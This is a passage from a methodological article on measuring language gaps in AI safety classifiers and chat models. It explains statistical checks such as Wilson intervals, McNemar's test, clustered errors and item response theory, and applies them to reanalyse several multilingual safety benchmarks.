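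The paper compares each model's English score with its score on all four languages and describes this as isolating the effect of the non-English prompts. But the four-language score includes the English prompts, and only 75% of the prompts are non-English, so the printed difference is three quarters of the gap between English and the other three languages. The last column below gives the full gap (author's arithmetic).

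| Model | English | All four languages | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest published drop, 0.12, which implies a gap of about 0.16. Because the published scores are rounded, the gap could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.17. For the 12 models with scores below 1, the correction raises the mean drop from about 0.03 to 0.04, so it doesn't overturn the paper's conclusion that most models are modestly less safe outside English.

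The non-English portion has more effect on the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranks sixth of the 14 models on English prompts but joint tenth on all four languages combined. DeepSeek V3.2 scores well below Gemini in English, 0.49 to 0.65, and just below it on all four languages, 0.52 to 0.53. On the three non-English languages alone, DeepSeek leads 0.53 to 0.49 (author's arithmetic). Both published columns put Gemini ahead, which would mislead someone choosing between the two models for users in Japan or Brazil.

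The corrected figure might still mislead readers, because the paper doesn't report the three languages separately. Gemini's 0.49 could come from scores of about 0.49 in each language, or from 0.65 in two of them, the same as in English, and 0.17 in the third (author's arithmetic).

Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, score a perfect 1.00 in every column, so their shift is zero. The paper attributes this entirely to filters in front of the models, which blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Since the benchmark contains only harmful prompts, filters that blocked all traffic would get the same result. The paper acknowledges that it did not measure how often the filters reject harmless requests. A zero shift at 1.00 could therefore come from excellent multilingual filtering, from a filter that blocks far too much, or from anything in between.

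### Three meanings of "it matters"

People who ask whether the non-English portion matters may mean quite different things. The table uses the invented 1,000-item test and the rival with 92% accuracy in English and 80% in other languages.

| What "it matters" means | Check | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The headline figure would be different without it | Removal test, reported with the share | Accuracy rises from 91.5% to 95% |
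| A ranking or verdict would be different | Removal test for every classifier and against the pass mark, then traffic reweighting | The same classifier leads either way, but it passes a 93% mark only without the non-English items, and the rival wins above 13% non-English traffic |
| People who write in a given language get less protection | Both error rates in that language, compared with a constant answer | The classifier misses 76% of harmful non-English items, still to be split by language |

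A researcher comparing a new result with an older English-only one needs the figure, while a company choosing a supplier needs the ranking, calculated for its own traffic. Neither is much use to a Thai speaker. The size of the shift doesn't matter for protection in Thai, because a failure in Thai is just as bad for Thai users whether the language makes up 1% of the test set or half of it.

*HerHealthEval* (2026) tests whether language models can tell which messages about women's health call for a doctor, using 540 matched messages in each of English, French and Arabic. After fine-tuning on multilingual data, one model's overall results changed only modestly. The share of urgent cases it wrongly treated as routine stayed at about 71% in English, which was already poor. But in French and Arabic, that share rose from about 63% to 99.4%, or roughly 173 of 174 cases. The model's French and Arabic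 answers agreed 99.1% of the time because it called nearly everything routine in both languages.

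## Separating a language gap from chance, translation errors and wrong labels

If a classifier catches 90% of the harmful prompts in English and 60% in Thai, it may be worse at Thai. The gap could also be due to chance, if there are too few Thai items, or to translation errors, wrong labels, harder subjects in the Thai items, or a threshold that suits only English scores. Researchers can check each of these separately, and chance takes the least work to check.

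### How much chance can explain

If a classifier gets 60% of 100 Thai items right, another 100 items of the same kind would probably give a somewhat different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range built so that, over many repeated tests, about 95% of such ranges contain the true accuracy. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a share p of n items. It extends by a margin on either side of a centre:

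centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n),

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 60% of 100 items, the interval runs from 50.2% to 69.1%, or about 10 points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. With 400 items, the interval is 55.1% to 64.7%.

Many papers use the simpler formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). It gives nearly the same answer here but fails when p is near 0 or 1. If a classifier misses none of 20 harmful items, the simple formula gives a miss rate of zero with no margin of error, while the Wilson interval goes up to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

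For error rates, n is the number of harmful items or the number of safe items, depending on the rate, not the size of the whole slice. One part of SEA-SafeguardBench has only eight harmful Burmese prompts. A classifier that caught six of them would have a recall of 75%, with an interval from 41% to 93%.

### Comparing the same items in two languages

A parallel benchmark allows a much more precise comparison because it gives the classifier the same requests in both languages. A hypothetical one might contain 200 harmful prompts, each in English and Thai.

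| | Caught in Thai | Missed in Thai | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught in English | 164 | 16 | 180 |
| Missed in English | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 168 | 32 | 200 |

Recall is 90% in English and 84% in Thai. McNemar's test ignores the 180 prompts with the same result in both languages, since they don't show which language is harder for the classifier. Of the other 20, the classifier missed 16 only in Thai and 4 only in English. If the two languages were equally hard, each of these 20 prompts would be equally likely to be missed in either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time. A test that treated the English and Thai prompts as unrelated would give about 7%, which many researchers would dismiss as chance.

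The gap also needs an interval. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a method for comparing two models that answer the same questions, which works just as well for one classifier in two languages. The standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences between the English and Thai results, divided by the square root of the number of items. In the example, the gap is 6 points, give or take 4.3. Without pairing the results by item, the margin would be 6.6 points.

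It's best to run the test separately on harmful and safe items. If Thai has 20 more misses than English and 20 fewer false alarms, a test on all items together would find no difference.

### Translations of one prompt are not independent

PolyGuardPrompts has 27,600 non-English pairs, translated from 1,725 English pairs. If a classifier misses an unusual request in French, it will probably miss it in Italian too. A confidence interval calculated as if the 27,600 pairs were independent is therefore too narrow.

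Miller's correction groups related items into clusters. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula as

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, s_i is the score on item i and s̄ is the mean score. The sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. When two translations of a prompt tend to be right or wrong together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

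For clusters of equal size m, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two items in a cluster. With 16 translations and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the factor is 8.5, so the 27,600 pairs carry about as much information as 3,250 independent ones. At 85% accuracy, the margin of error grows from 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points.

F1 and AUC have no such simple formula, but a bootstrap works for any score. The researcher draws 1,725 source items at random, with replacement, and includes every language version of each item drawn. They compute the score, repeat this a few thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The same method gives an interval for the shift in the removal test. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, resamples whole clusters this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition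 Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with paraphrases of a question. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

A cluster sometimes needs to include more than the translations of one prompt. In BabelSafe, the queries written for one regulatory rule belong together, because a classifier that misunderstands the rule may fail on all of them. Clustering by language is useful for estimating how well the classifier would do in untested languages, though sixteen languages are a small sample for that.

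*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* points out that the Wilson interval also assumes independent items. It is therefore fine for one language in which each source prompt appears once, but not for all the translations together.

### Many languages and small slices

With 16 languages to compare with English and a 5% significance level, chance alone would produce at least one apparent gap 56% of the time if the tests were independent. Holm's correction keeps that figure at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no gap) from smallest to largest. The smallest must be below 0.05/16, the next below 0.05/15, and so on. The procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the reported gaps.

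*evalci* applies either correction to all the comparisons run, including those a user might prefer to leave out. This matters for languages because people tend to notice the worst one first and test it afterwards. However, correcting also makes real failures harder to detect, so the less strict method is better when the next step is just to have a native speaker look at 50 items.

Small slices also benefit from partial pooling, which moves each language's score towards the overall mean, and moves it further when the language has fewer items. A simple version is

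adjusted score = (n × slice score + C × overall mean) / (n + C),

where C says how many items' worth of weight the overall mean gets. Suppose average recall is 85% and C is 20, which fits languages whose true recall typically differs from the average by about 8 points. A language in which the classifier caught four of eight harmful prompts moves from 50% to 75%. One in which it caught 100 of 200 moves only from 50% to 53%. Mixed-effects models do the same thing more formally and estimate the spread between languages from the data.

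Partial pooling usually gives better estimates overall, but it can hide the failures that matter most. If the classifier is useless in the language with eight prompts, its adjusted score of 75% is far too high. The risk is greatest when most of the languages are European and the classifier does well on them, because pooling then pulls the scores for Thai or Hindi towards a high mean. A developer should print the raw counts next to the adjusted scores, and treat an adjusted score based on only a few prompts as a reason to collect more.

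### A small study worked through

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, in English and machine-translated into five other languages. The 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. Gaikwad excluded 25 requests for copyrighted text because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. That left 75 requests per language.

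None of the 75 English answers were unsafe, compared with 35 of the 375 answers in other languages (9.3%). Because English had no unsafe answers, each unsafe answer in another language is paired with a safe English one, so the published counts are enough for McNemar's test. The author calculated the last three columns, and the p-values are two-sided.

| Language | Unsafe of 75 | Wilson interval | McNemar p | After Holm |
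|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 to 4.9% | | |
| Swahili | 8 | 5.5 to 19.7% | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Bengali | 8 | 5.5 to 19.7% | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| Hindi | 7 | 4.6 to 18.0% | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 4.6 to 18.0% | 0.016 | 0.047 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 2.9 to 14.7% | 0.063 | 0.063 |

Four of the five languages differ from English at the 5% level after correction, and Tagalog falls just short. That doesn't show that Tagalog is safer than the other four, because the difference between five failures and eight could easily be due to chance.

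Gaikwad pooled the five non-English languages and compared them with English using Fisher's exact test, which gave p = 0.0013. That test treats all 450 answers as independent, but answers to translations of the same request may be related. A test that accounts for this shuffles the six language labels within each request. If only one of a request's six versions fails, the failure has a 5/6 chance of being assigned to a language other than English. If the 35 failures came from 35 different requests, the probability that none would be assigned to English is (5/6)³⁵, or about 0.17%. The probability is lower still if some failures share a request (author's arithmetic). The difference from English is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

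The size of the difference is much less certain. The interval for the pooled 9.3% is 6.8 to 12.7% if the answers are independent. In the worst case, where the five translations of a request always fail together, the sample is effectively 75 observations and the interval is 4.6 to 18.0% (author's arithmetic).

None of this shows that the chat model is the cause. The table would look much the same if Llama Guard wrongly flagged one in ten harmless answers outside English and none in English. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody checked for this. In Yoruba, 24% of the answers to contextual requests, which come with a background passage, were labelled unsafe, but that is six answers, and no Yoruba speaker has read them. False alarms by Llama Guard would make the true rates lower than the published ones, although Gaikwad suggests reading the published rates as a lower bound because fully localised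 prompts expose more failures.

### Mistranslated items

The best way to check translations is to have native speakers compare them with the originals. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), native speakers did this for MultiJail's 315 prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They rated 40 of the 945 translations as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. Together these make up 11% of the translations, although MultiJail's creators say native speakers translated the dataset.

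A few of the translation errors removed the harm altogether. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and a request about selling drugs to children became one about medicine. In Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink became one about secretly drinking it.

Such counts limit how much of a gap mistranslation can explain. If 4% of a set of harmful prompts lost their harm in translation and the classifier marked them all as safe, its miss rate would rise by at most 4 points. Even if all 11% lost their harm, that would explain at most 11 points of the 30-point gap between English and Thai in the opening example. The counts have to come from the translations being tested, since the error rate may be far higher for another translator or language.

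Comparing the output of two translation systems is cheaper. Gaikwad kept only requests whose two translations were reasonably similar, with a chrF score above 0.3 (a measure of how many short character sequences two texts share). This changed the unsafe rate in each language by at most 2.4 points. The check catches random garbling, but it can miss a mistake that both systems make, such as mistranslating "hot-wire", and it can reject good translations that share few words.

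Automatic quality scores cannot replace review by native speakers. Zhang and colleagues compared four such scores with their reviewers' ratings and found average correlations of 0.29 for Bengali, 0.24 for Thai and 0.09 for Chinese. They are encouraged that the scores do no worse in Bengali than in the other two languages, but with correlations this low, the scores miss many translations that a person would reject.

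A researcher can also translate the missed Thai items back into English with a different system and run the classifier on them again. If it now flags them, the Thai translations kept the harmful content, and the classifier probably works less well in Thai. If it still misses them, a person should check whether the requests are still harmful.

### Wrong labels

The *HaloGuard 1.0* review that turned up the Spanish prompt about Facebook photos covered 1,420 apparent errors on English benchmarks. Using their own written safety policy as the standard, the developers judged the benchmark label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the classifier wrong in 648 (45.6%), and left 41 undecided.

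The developers attributed 77% of the apparent misses to wrong labels, but only 3% of the false alarms. The prompts labelled harmful included "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for a plan for world domination. After the corrections, the smaller model's FNR fell from 9.5% to 3.1%, its FPR fell from 4.3% to 3.2%, and its F1 rose from 90.9 to 95.3.

These examples are convincing, but the method favours the classifier because the developers reviewed only its apparent errors. Suppose that 100 harmless prompts are labelled harmful, and the classifier passes 70 and flags 30. The review changes the 70 apparent misses to correct verdicts. The 30 false alarms still count as catches because nobody reviews them. The developers call the corrected figures a conservative lower bound because they didn't review every error, but they can't know that without checking the apparent successes too. They also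 judged their own product by their own policy, and an operator with a stricter policy might agree with the benchmark's labels more often.

When comparing languages, it's crucial to review the labels in every language the same way. If a developer corrected only the English labels, English FNR would fall from 9.5% to 3.1%. A language that also started at 9.5% would then seem 6.4 points worse, even though the classifier treats both languages alike. In a fair review, reviewers check a random sample of items in each language, including those the classifier got right, without seeing the classifier's verdicts.

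In a parallel benchmark, a wrong English label is usually wrong in every translation, so comparing the same items across languages cancels much of the error. The error remains if the classifier treats the mislabeled items differently from one language to another. MultiJail's creators present all its prompts as adversarial, but when Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording, it rated 45 of the 315 as benign or mostly harmless. One of them is a question about how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. A classifier that passes this prompt in English and flags it in Swahili is over-flagging in Swahili, but because the prompt is labeled adversarial, the flag counts as a correct detection and raises the classifier's measured recall in Swahili.

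### Different content

When the items differ between languages, the gap may come from their subjects rather than the language. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of violent requests and 30% of fraud requests in both English and Indonesian. If the harmful English items are 80% violence and 20% fraud, and the Indonesian ones are 20% violence and 80% fraud, the FNR is 10% in English and 25% in Indonesian.

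Standardisation corrects for this. The researcher computes the FNR for each category within each language, then averages the categories using the same weights for both languages. With equal weights, both languages have an average FNR of 17.5%, so the gap disappears. Correcting F1 for the share of harmful items follows the same idea. Standardisation needs enough items in every category, and it doesn't work for harms that exist in only one place.

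*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models with 450 attack prompts for each of ten countries. Half of the subcategories of harm, such as online drug trafficking, are the same for every country. The others are local, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. Across ten leading models, attacks succeeded 45.3% of the time in the local subcategories and 44.2% in the shared ones. So the local topics explain little of the differences between countries, although the prompts in the shared subcategories also mention local banks and apps.

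### Weaker general language ability

A model might also do worse in a language because it understands that language less well in general. To test this, Choi and colleagues gave the ten models the same 500 questions from Global-MMLU, a multilingual test of general knowledge, in each of the ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher accuracy went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47). After they removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03.

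The drop to −0.03 needs careful interpretation because removing the language averages also removes any effect of ability that is the same for every model. The averages are more informative.

| Language and country | General knowledge, % correct | Successful attacks, % |
|---|---|---|
| English, US | 89.2 | 34.5 |
| Spanish, Spain | 87.7 | 48.3 |
| Turkish, Türkiye | 84.5 | 39.1 |
| Korean, South Korea | 84.4 | 52.8 |
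| Arabic, UAE | 84.7 | 57.0 |

Turkish and Korean have almost the same knowledge score but differ by nearly 14 points in successful attacks. Across all ten languages, average knowledge score and average attack success have a correlation of −0.43, but without English it is only −0.05 (author's arithmetic). There are only ten pairs of averages, and the knowledge scores span less than five points, but general ability still seems to explain little of the variation outside English. A regression by Choi and colleagues also supports this. It already included each chat model and its knowledge score, and adding a separate term for each language explained another 3.4% of the variance in successful attacks (p = 0.00003).

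These language terms could reflect differences between countries, because the study pairs each language with only one country. The high success rate in Arabic might come from the language, the requests in the UAE prompts, or unusually strong attacks. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain, Mexico and Argentina.

Another way to separate the effects of language and local content is to change only the language. Choi and colleagues tried this in a second part of the benchmark, which tests whether a model notices a cultural blunder hidden in an ordinary request. In seven countries, asking in English instead of the local language changed the score by at most 6.3 points, up in some countries and down in others. The difference between India and South Korea was larger, with average scores of 37.7% and 59.8% on local-language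 prompts. Content therefore seems to matter more than language for cultural blunders, though this may not be true of attacks. For safety classifiers, the in-the-wild part of SEA-SafeguardBench allows the same comparison.

### A badly placed threshold

The first way to check whether a shared threshold causes the gap is to compute the AUC within each language. If the AUC is 0.97 in both English and Thai, but the FNR is 10% in English and 40% in Thai, the threshold is the likely cause. If the Thai AUC is 0.80, moving the threshold will only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

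The second check is to recalibrate. The researcher chooses a Thai threshold on half the Thai items, so that its FPR matches the English FPR, and measures the FNR on the other half. Whatever gap remains isn't due to the threshold. Using the same items for both steps would make the new threshold look better than it is. For the same reason, all versions of a source prompt should stay in the same half.

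Recalibration needs many safe items. With 100 of them, a 5% FPR depends on the five highest scores, and the true FPR could be from about 2% to 11%. Recalibration also needs the classifier's scores, which an operator may not have. With only the classifier's labels, an operator can rule out a pure threshold problem if both error rates are higher than in English, as they appear to be for the smaller HaloGuard model in Hindi.

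*HaloGuard 1.0* describes separate thresholds for different kinds of harm, set on held-out data after training. The same method would work for languages, although the developers don't report trying it.

### An item-response model

The checks so far take one explanation at a time. Zhang and colleagues estimate several together with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates how able a student is from how hard each question is. In their study, the students are chat models, the questions are MultiJail's harmful prompts, and a right answer is a safe one. The probability that model j responds safely to prompt i in language L is

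P(safe) = σ(α_i × [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ_j | How reliably model j responds safely in general |
| δ_jL | How much safer model j is in language L than its general level suggests (negative if less safe) |
| β_i | How hard prompt i is to handle safely in English |
| γ_L | How much harder language L makes prompts for all the models |
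| τ_iL | How much harder prompt i is in language L than the other terms predict |
| α_i | How sharply prompt i separates safer models from less safe ones |

A model with θ = 0.92, the average in the study, has a 92% probability of responding safely in English to a prompt with β = 0 and the average α of 2.72. In a language with γ = 0.3, the probability falls to 84% for every prompt with the same β and α. If the prompt is also badly translated, with τ = 1, the probability falls to 26% (author's arithmetic, with invented values for β, γ and τ).

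The data alone can't determine all these values, because raising γ by 0.5 in one language and lowering every τ in that language by 0.5 would leave the predictions unchanged. The researchers therefore set γ, δ and τ to zero in English. They also chose 40 "anchor" prompts that seemed to behave alike in all the languages, and the model keeps τ close to zero for these prompts. For the others, they used a horseshoe prior, a form of partial pooling that pulls most values of τ towards zero but lets a few stay large.

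The study covered 16 chat models under up to four sampling settings each, for 61 configurations. Each configuration answered 315 prompts ten times in each of ten languages, giving about 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded them, and in a sample of 300, two of the researchers agreed with its safe-or-unsafe verdicts 93% and 97% of the time.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 for xAI's Grok and all four for DeepSeek. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Removing the responses where Grok failed to understand the prompt, 2.2% of those checked, barely changed the result, so misunderstood Bengali prompts probably don't explain the gap. The 61 configurations are not independent, since many are the same model at different settings, but counting each model once gives almost the same share, 6 of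 16.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six of the 50 most extreme values in the reviewed languages had a poor translation, compared with about two expected by chance. The reviewers also looked at 30 extreme cases with perfect translations and thought that 12 involved a cultural mismatch, such as a prompt about US Social Security numbers.

Zhang and colleagues also report that large values of τ cluster in physical harms such as theft. Much of this comes from a single prompt about hot-wiring a car, which accounts for seven of the 15 largest values, each in a different language. Without those seven, the average for theft among the top 100 drops from 4.0 to 2.1, lower than for most other kinds of harm (author's arithmetic).

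The anchors are the weakest part of the method. In simulations where half the prompts were harder in translation and none were easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were affected prompts, which is worse than picking at random. With equal numbers of harder and easier prompts, only 4% were affected. Individual values of τ also depend on the reference language. When another language replaces English, the lists of the 100 largest values overlap only partly.

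The language term γ can include the effects of translation flaws. If a translator makes every Thai prompt slightly vaguer, Thai will appear to be a harder or easier language than it is. The method can find individual prompts that were badly translated, but not a flaw that affects all of them equally.

### Adapting the model to classifiers

MultiJail's prompts nearly all carry a harmful label. A version for classifiers needs safe items too, and has to distinguish a tendency to flag from an ability to tell harmful from safe. One way to write it is

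P(flagged) = σ(b_jL + d_jL × y_i + u_iL),

where y_i is 1 for a harmful item and −1 for a safe one. Here b_jL is how readily classifier j flags text in language L, and d_jL is how well it tells the two kinds apart. If b differs between Thai and English but d doesn't, the classifier needs a new threshold. If d is lower in Thai, the classifier is worse at Thai. The last term, u_iL, belongs to the item and is the same for every classifier, so a large value points to a bad translation or a wrong label.

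The benchmark's labels would replace the judge, removing the judge's errors but leaving any errors in the labels. Most classifiers give the same result each time they run on the same item, so one run per item would usually be enough instead of ten.

The model needs many classifiers, because with only one, a missed Thai item could reflect either a bad translation or a weakness of that classifier. Even a dozen may not be enough, because classifiers trained on the same datasets tend to make the same mistakes.

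Counting how many classifiers flag each prompt gives some of the benefit without fitting a model. If 12 of 13 classifiers flag a prompt in English and none flags its Thai version, a Thai speaker should read that prompt first. If only one of the 13 fails to flag the Thai version, then probably the translation is fine and that classifier has a problem with Thai.

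## What per-language results show

### One benchmark, three verdicts

Singh and colleagues ran four models on LinguaSafe, a multilingual safety benchmark, and published an F1 score for each of seven languages. Three of the models are safety classifiers, and the fourth, Gemma 3-4B, is the general-purpose model that NVIDIA turned into Nemotron 3.5.

| Language | Gemma 3-4B | Nemotron 3.5 | Granite Guardian 3.3 | Qwen3Guard |
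|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.704 | 0.713 | 0.713 | 0.759 |
| Chinese | 0.702 | 0.741 | 0.713 | 0.779 |
| Russian | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.766 |
| Arabic | 0.660 | 0.691 | 0.643 | 0.732 |
| Korean | 0.674 | 0.689 | 0.606 | 0.745 |
| Vietnamese | 0.676 | 0.719 | 0.591 | 0.779 |
| Thai | 0.662 | 0.710 | 0.526 | 0.742 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Nemotron and Qwen3Guard score about the same in English as on average. Granite Guardian ties with Nemotron in English but scores 18 points lower in Thai. Someone who tested both only in English would have no reason to prefer either. Granite's average of 0.64 suggests a problem but doesn't show which languages are affected. Granite does as well in Chinese as in English, so the problem doesn't affect every non-English language.

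From English to Thai, Nemotron's score drops 0.3 points, Qwen3Guard's 1.7, Gemma's 4.2 and Granite's 18.7. If the Thai items were harder or badly translated, all four models should lose points, so the items probably explain only a few points of Granite's drop. The table doesn't include error rates, so it's unclear which kind of error caused the rest. Granite's column may also be unreliable, because the same appendix lists an impossible pair of figures for it on XSafety.

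NVIDIA's training raised Gemma's F1 by 0.9 points in English and by an average of 3.5 points in the other six languages. Vietnamese and Russian were not among the 12 training languages, but their average gain of 3.8 points was similar to the 3.3-point average for the four that were (author's arithmetic).

### The same classifier on translated prompts

Nemotron looks less even on PolyGuardPrompts, where every language has the same requests. A dagger marks the author's arithmetic.

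| Model and task | English | Mean of 11 other languages† | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, prompts | 0.846 | 0.799 | 0.781 (Thai) |
| Gemma, prompts | 0.809 | 0.764 | 0.728 (Thai) |
| Nemotron, responses | 0.772 | 0.750 | 0.728 (Japanese) |
| Gemma, responses | 0.669 | 0.677 | 0.655 (Arabic) |

On prompts, Nemotron scores highest in English and next highest in Spanish, 3.4 points behind. The other 11 languages are within about three points of each other. With 1,725 prompts per language, the margin of error on the difference between two languages is roughly three points, and less if the comparison pairs the items (author's arithmetic). The English lead is therefore probably real, though small.

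On LinguaSafe, NVIDIA's training cut the English lead from 2.7 points to 0.1. On PolyGuardPrompts, it left the lead on prompts unchanged at just under five points. On responses, Gemma scored slightly higher outside English, but after the training Nemotron scored two points higher in English. So the size of Nemotron's English lead depends on the benchmark. One possible reason is that only the English items in PolyGuardPrompts are original, so translation errors can lower scores in every other language.

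Nemotron scores 0.807 in Hindi and 0.781 in Thai on what appear to be the same items, so HaloGuard's low scores in those languages can't be explained by the items being unusable.

### A small gap in ten Indian languages

In *IndicGuard*, Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained another classifier from Gemma 3-4B, this time on English and ten Indian languages. Its F1 score in English is higher than its mean across the other ten languages by 1.2 points on prompts and 1.0 on responses. The test has 1,964 items per language, so chance alone could produce a difference of about two points between English and any one language (author's arithmetic).

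However, this test is easy for the classifier because the classifier's training data and the test items come from the same NVIDIA dataset, and Google Translate produced the versions in other languages. A small gap between the English and Tamil scores is good evidence that the classifier handles machine-translated Tamil about as well as English, but much weaker evidence about the Tamil that people type, which includes slang, misspellings and English words.

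The English lead on prompts also comes almost entirely from one kind of item.

| Kind of prompt | English | Mean of the ten Indian languages† | English lead† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic harms | 87.2 | 86.7 | 0.5 |
| Culture-specific | 84.7 | 85.1 | −0.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 95.1 | 91.9 | 3.2 |

Jailbreaks are prompts meant to trick a model, and they may no longer work after translation. The culture-specific items were originally in Hindi, so their English versions are translations too, and English ranks only eighth of the 11 languages on these items. But Hindi ranks seventh, so having the original wording doesn't guarantee a high score.

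The classifier does worse in six languages it was not trained on. Its F1 on prompts falls from a mean of 88.0 in the training languages to 83.9 in Nepali, 76.9 in Dogri and 75.3 in Konkani. The drop is between 9 and 13 points for three of the six languages (author's arithmetic), though Bramhecha and colleagues call it marginal, at about 4 to 8%. If these items were also machine-translated, poor Dogri and Konkani translations may account for part of the drop.

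The evidence on false alarms is poor. Bramhecha and colleagues report that IndicGuard wrongly flagged none of the safe prompts in XSTest, a 450-prompt English test of over-flagging. But their percentages fit a calculation that counted only one prompt as safe. With that count, 263 flags among 449 "unsafe" prompts give their 58.57%, and 264 correct verdicts out of 450 give their overall 58.67%. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, so 263 flags would include at least 63 safe prompts (this report's arithmetic).

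### Tamil, and a drop between two benchmarks

Chua and colleagues tested 13 systems on RabakBench, which has the same 1,341 items in Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. These are the F1 scores of eight of those systems.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 81.7 | 86.6 | 81.6 | 76.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 60.5 | 54.2 | 65.9 | 73.8 |
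| Llama Guard 3 8B | 54.8 | 53.1 | 52.8 | 46.8 |
| DuoGuard 0.5B | 42.3 | 58.2 | 36.2 | 43.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.9 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 2.3 |
| Perspective API | 37.8 | 50.5 | 24.3 | 1.0 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrail | 66.5 | 0.6 | 18.5 | 0.6 |

WildGuard scores nearly the same as Qwen3Guard in Singlish but 81 points lower in Tamil. Its Tamil F1 of 2.3 means it caught between 12 and 16 of the roughly 1,027 harmful items (author's arithmetic). The Tamil translations had weaker quality checks than the others, but Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard flag most of the harmful ones, so most of them probably still read as harmful. Amazon's system caught only about three harmful items each in Chinese and Tamil. Scores that low look more like a lack of language coverage in the product's default settings, which Chua and colleagues used throughout, than poor classification.

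Chua and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing WildGuard's average of 86.1 on standard English benchmarks with its average of 47.27 on RabakBench. But the benchmarks differ in topics, labels and shares of harmful items as well as language. RabakBench has no standard English version to serve as a baseline. The closest is Singlish, on which WildGuard scores 78.9. So about seven points of the drop appear before any translation, and the other 32 come from averaging in Chinese, Malay and Tamil.

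The same comparison is more misleading for DuoGuard, which drops from 74.9 on English benchmarks to 45.0 on RabakBench. It scores only 42.3 in Singlish, so the other three languages raise its average. WildGuard needs better Tamil and Malay, but a developer who read DuoGuard's drop the same way would fix the wrong problem, because its low score comes from RabakBench's content or labels, or from Singlish itself.

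Llama Guard 4's F1 score on RabakBench is 13 points higher in Tamil than in Singlish, but without false positive rates there is no way to tell whether it works better in Tamil. It could have gained those points just by flagging more Tamil text, including harmless text. A program that flagged everything in the benchmark would get an F1 of about 87, which is higher than the average of any of the 13 systems.

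The published confidence intervals are too narrow for judging smaller differences. The interval for Amazon's Singlish score runs from 66.42 to 66.58, but with 1,341 items it should extend about 2.6 points on either side of the score. The published width fits an interval for the mean of 1,000 bootstrap scores, not for the score itself (author's arithmetic). Llama Guard 3's two-point difference between Singlish and Malay therefore looks significant in the table but could easily be due to chance.

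### African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in English and ten African languages. Professionals from six African countries, including health workers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote the original questions. For each question, language models then wrote a policy and two conversations, one in which the chatbot follows the policy and one in which it breaks it. The researchers used Google Translate to produce the African-language versions and discarded those that scored low on an automatic quality measure.

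The classifier has to decide whether the chatbot broke the policy. The researchers tested this in English, then with African-language conversations and English policies, and then with both in the African language.

| Model | English | African conversation, English policy | Both African |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
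| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
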